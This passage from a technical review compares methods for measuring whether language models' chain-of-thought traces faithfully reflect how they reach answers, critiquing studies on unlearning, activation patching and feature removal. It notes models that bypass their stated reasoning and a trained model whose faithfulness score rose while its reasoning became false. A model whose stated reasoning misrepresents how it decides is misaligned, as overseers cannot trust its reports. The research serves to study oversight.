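After unlearning, the model answers without a trace in its context, so this procedure can't show whether the model uses the text of its trace. Tutek and colleagues use the procedure to measure what they call parametric faithfulness, the match between the stated reasoning and the knowledge in the model's weights. They contrast this with contextual faithfulness, the dependence of the answer on the words in the trace, which is what text edits test.

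A step can pass one test and fail the other. One question in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, asks what decaying vegetation helps to make possible. The answer is gas-powered motors, because vegetation turns into fossil fuels. Suppose the trace states that gasoline comes from fossil fuels, but the model's answer depends on the same fact stored in its weights and not on the trace. Making the model unlearn the fact would change the answer, but falsifying the sentence in the trace would not.

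The Huhulian trace could give the opposite result. The 24 percent comes from the question, and the model works out 0.072 as it reasons, so neither is a fact stored in the weights. If the model takes its answer from the written 0.072, editing that figure would change the answer, but unlearning would have no specific fact to remove. Training against those numbers might just make the model worse at arithmetic. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out math and code because the same numbers and operators recur in unrelated problems.

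Tutek and colleagues also kept only the questions that a model answered the same way with and without a trace. This makes it more plausible that both answers come from the same knowledge, but it excludes problems where the model needs to write down its reasoning.

### Patching the trace's tokens

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, keep the trace in place and change the activations at its tokens. They run the model once with a trace and once without, and copy activations from the second run over those at the trace's tokens in the first, one layer at a time. T is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer, or zero if it rises. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace, which gives a second fall, C. Their CoT Mediation Index is

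index = (T − C) / (T + C)

and they set it to zero if C is larger than T or if both are tiny. If T is 0.6 and C is 0.2, the index is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if T were 6 and C were 2, so it measures how specific the effect is to the trace's tokens, not how large it is.

The main test used 20 questions that require combining several facts. The highest layer-averaged index among 11 models was 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while Phi-4, nearly four times as large, scored 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues think the smaller model's training in reasoning explains the difference. But Qwen3-8B, which was also trained to reason, scored only 0.0014, and Qwen3-4B scored zero.

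They call results near zero "bypass regimes", in which the model seems to reach its answer without using the trace. They also caution that attention can carry information out of the trace's tokens in an early layer. If the position that produces the answer has already read the value 0.072 from the trace by layer 10, patching the trace at layer 20 will have no effect, even though the answer came from the trace. So a low score at one layer shows only that the answer no longer depends on the trace's tokens by that layer. Averaging over all the layers makes this harder to see, because a model that reads its trace in only two or three layers will get a low average.

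The patch can also create conflicting states. The trace's tokens now hold activations from a run that had no trace, while later tokens still hold information that earlier layers drew from the real trace. Subtracting C is meant to remove the damage that patching does wherever it is applied, although Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that some may remain.

That subtraction works only if the control patch changes something. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if both runs start with the same prompt, their activations before the trace are identical and swapping them does nothing. C would then be zero for those tokens. If C were zero for all the control tokens, the index would be 1 whenever T was large enough to count. Patches from a trace the model wrote for a different question might work better, because they would at least replace one trace's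 activations with another's.

### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts that the model uses both with and without its trace. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as cultural heritage in a question about Chinese folk art.

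The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after its reasoning trace. The researchers find the features that are active at the answer position in both runs. They then subtract those features from the direct run and measure how much the probability of the answer drops. They take a large drop to mean that the trace draws on concepts that really support the model's answer.

They compared this with removing other features. The table shows the fall in probability on easy science questions, in percentage points and averaged over layers:

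| Features removed | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both runs | 92.4 | 81.0 | 37.1 |
| Random, active only in the direct run | 17.8 | 6.6 | 19.5 |
| Random, with the same total size of change | 13.9 | 6.9 | 17.3 |
| The strongest in the direct run, shared or not | 93.5 | 81.9 | 36.6 |

The third row addresses one kind of distribution shift, since any large change to an activation might disturb the later layers. In Qwen and Gemma, random changes of the same size did far less harm. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its direct run averaged 13.5 shared features and only 5.2 unshared ones, too few to remove an equal number. Per feature, removing the unshared ones seems to have done at least as much damage as removing the shared ones.

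In the last row, removing the strongest features had nearly the same effect as removing the shared ones, perhaps because strong features tend to be active in both runs. Wang and colleagues present this as a success for the shared features, which they hadn't selected for strength. But it also suggests a simpler explanation for the results, because knowing that a feature is shared may add little to knowing that it is strong.

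Subtracting a feature sets it to zero, which is normal for any single feature because each is inactive on most inputs. But subtracting about half of all the active features at once, as happened in the Qwen models, may leave a combination that the later layers have never processed. The researchers therefore also ran the reverse test, keeping only the shared features. On average, this fully restored the probability of the answer, while keeping random features restored 45% of it. To exclude features that merely encode an answer letter, they also removed those that appear for more than 90% of questions. This made no difference in Qwen, but it eliminated 70% of the effect in Llama on a set of logic questions.

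These controls support the claim that the shared features matter for the answer, but they don't show that the trace matters. Both runs contain the same question, and Wang and colleagues keep only cases in which both give the same answer, so the shared features could come from the question. If a model ignored its trace completely, its activation at the answer would be the same in both runs. Every active feature would then count as shared, and removing them all would give the largest possible fall, so the trace would score as highly faithful. Giving the model a trace about an unrelated question would be a useful check, since features that are still shared can't come from the trace's content.

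### Do the measures agree?

Wang and colleagues compared their measure with older ones, using Llama 3.1 8B on the logic questions. Its rank correlation was about 0.10 with the text-editing tests and 0.25 with unlearning. They see these low correlations as a sign that the measures capture different things. That may be right, but noise in any of the measures would also lower the correlations, and the comparison covers only one model and one set of questions.

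Sun and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to do better on one test also improves on the others. They sampled 40 traces for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model on every test. They used three models with four to eight billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

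Training toward a text-based test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training toward the unlearning score raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases, and Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target. But the 55 cases leave out one version of Llama on LogiQA because its contextual scores were exceptionally poor. Only one of its five scores improved, and that by 0.0001. Including it makes the total 48 of 60, or 80%. The rate in the other direction was 83%, and that count included the versions of Llama trained in the same way. The counts therefore support a positive link between the two kinds of test, but they don't show that either is a more reliable target.

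The strength of the link between the two kinds of test varied a lot. On OpenBookQA, training toward the filler test raised the unlearning score 83% as much as training on that score directly, while training toward inserted mistakes raised it only 21% as much. Text-based tests also conflicted with one another. Training a model to react more to mistakes lowered its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because models score higher on the paraphrasing test when they don't react.

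Some of the shared gains may reflect general improvement. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every trained model. Several of the text tests measure how much the model's confidence in its answer drops when its trace is damaged, and confidence can drop more if it starts higher. Sun and colleagues compare the trained models with the original ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen traces would show how much of the gain comes from training itself.

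A better score also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In one example, the question was which wheel would stop a car quickest. After training, a model's reasoning was that wet brake pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and it chose the wet pads. The early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 because the false reasoning now supported the wrong answer.

Sun and colleagues also compared the traces that each test ranked highest. About 95% of the traces with the best unlearning scores counted as contextually faithful, while only 15% to 25% of those with the best text-test scores also ranked first on the unlearning test. These figures can't be compared directly because the first only requires a trace to pass, while the second requires both tests to rank the same trace first out of 40.

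### Testing the tests

None of these comparisons can show which measure is right, because nobody knows how the models really reached their answers. Zaman and Srivastava tried to create cases with a known answer, including the two copies of a model that deny Rihanna is a singer for different reasons. They call their measure causal diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which F(matching explanation) > F(mismatched explanation)

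F is a faithfulness test's score, and the matching explanation is the one that fits the edited model's knowledge. Chance level is again 0.5.

Their counting task works in the same way. The question asks how many of "countertop," "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and the answer is two. One copy of the model has the usual facts. The other has learned that countertops are fruits and grapes are furniture, so it should also answer two, but for a different reason. The other new tasks are analogies between cities and countries, and questions that combine several facts. These are the results for the tests that corrupt an explanation, with Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second:

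| Test | Analogies | Counting | Combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

No test did reliably better than chance on questions that combine facts. Some scores were far below chance, such as 0.266 for filler on the counting task with Gemma, which means the test consistently favored the mismatched explanation rather than choosing at random.

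This can happen partly because of how the filler score is defined. It is the model's confidence in its answer with the explanation, minus its confidence with dots in the explanation's place. The dots are almost the same for both explanations, so the second term nearly cancels, and the comparison mostly depends on which explanation makes the model more confident. A mismatched explanation can easily score higher, for example by stating the answer more directly.

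The form of the score also matters. With only yes or no verdicts, the score for early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.030 on the fact-checking task with Qwen. Most pairs presumably received the same verdict, which the formula counts as a failure. So a score of 0.030 doesn't mean that the test picked the wrong explanation 97% of the time, and 0.5 is not the right benchmark for tests with many ties.

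The ground truth may also be unreliable, because in the main experiments Zaman and Srivastava edited the model's knowledge by stating the new fact in the prompt. The fact is still available after the explanation is cut or replaced by dots, which could hide the model's reliance on the explanation. They repeated three of the tasks with a method that edits the weights. Scores were generally lower, but the pattern across the tests was similar, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96.

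The edits often failed on the analogies, so the scores in that column are weak evidence about the tests. Even where an edit made the model assign a higher probability to the matching explanation, this doesn't show that the model used the new fact to answer the question.

Even a perfect edit would determine only which facts the model holds. Suppose a model always bases its answer on the explanation it is given, whether or not that explanation matches those facts. A test that measured this dependence correctly would rate the matching and mismatched explanations equally, so it would score about 0.5 on causal diagnosticity and look useless. Causal diagnosticity is therefore better suited to judging tests of parametric faithfulness than tests of whether a model uses the words in its trace.

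Validating the second kind would require models known to differ in how they use a trace. Researchers could train one copy of a model on problems where the answer always follows the number written in the trace, even when that number is wrong, and another copy on the same problems where the answer always follows the question. They would then check on new problems that each copy behaves as intended. A good test of causal use should give the first copy a higher score, including on unedited traces, where both copies write the same text and reach the same answer.
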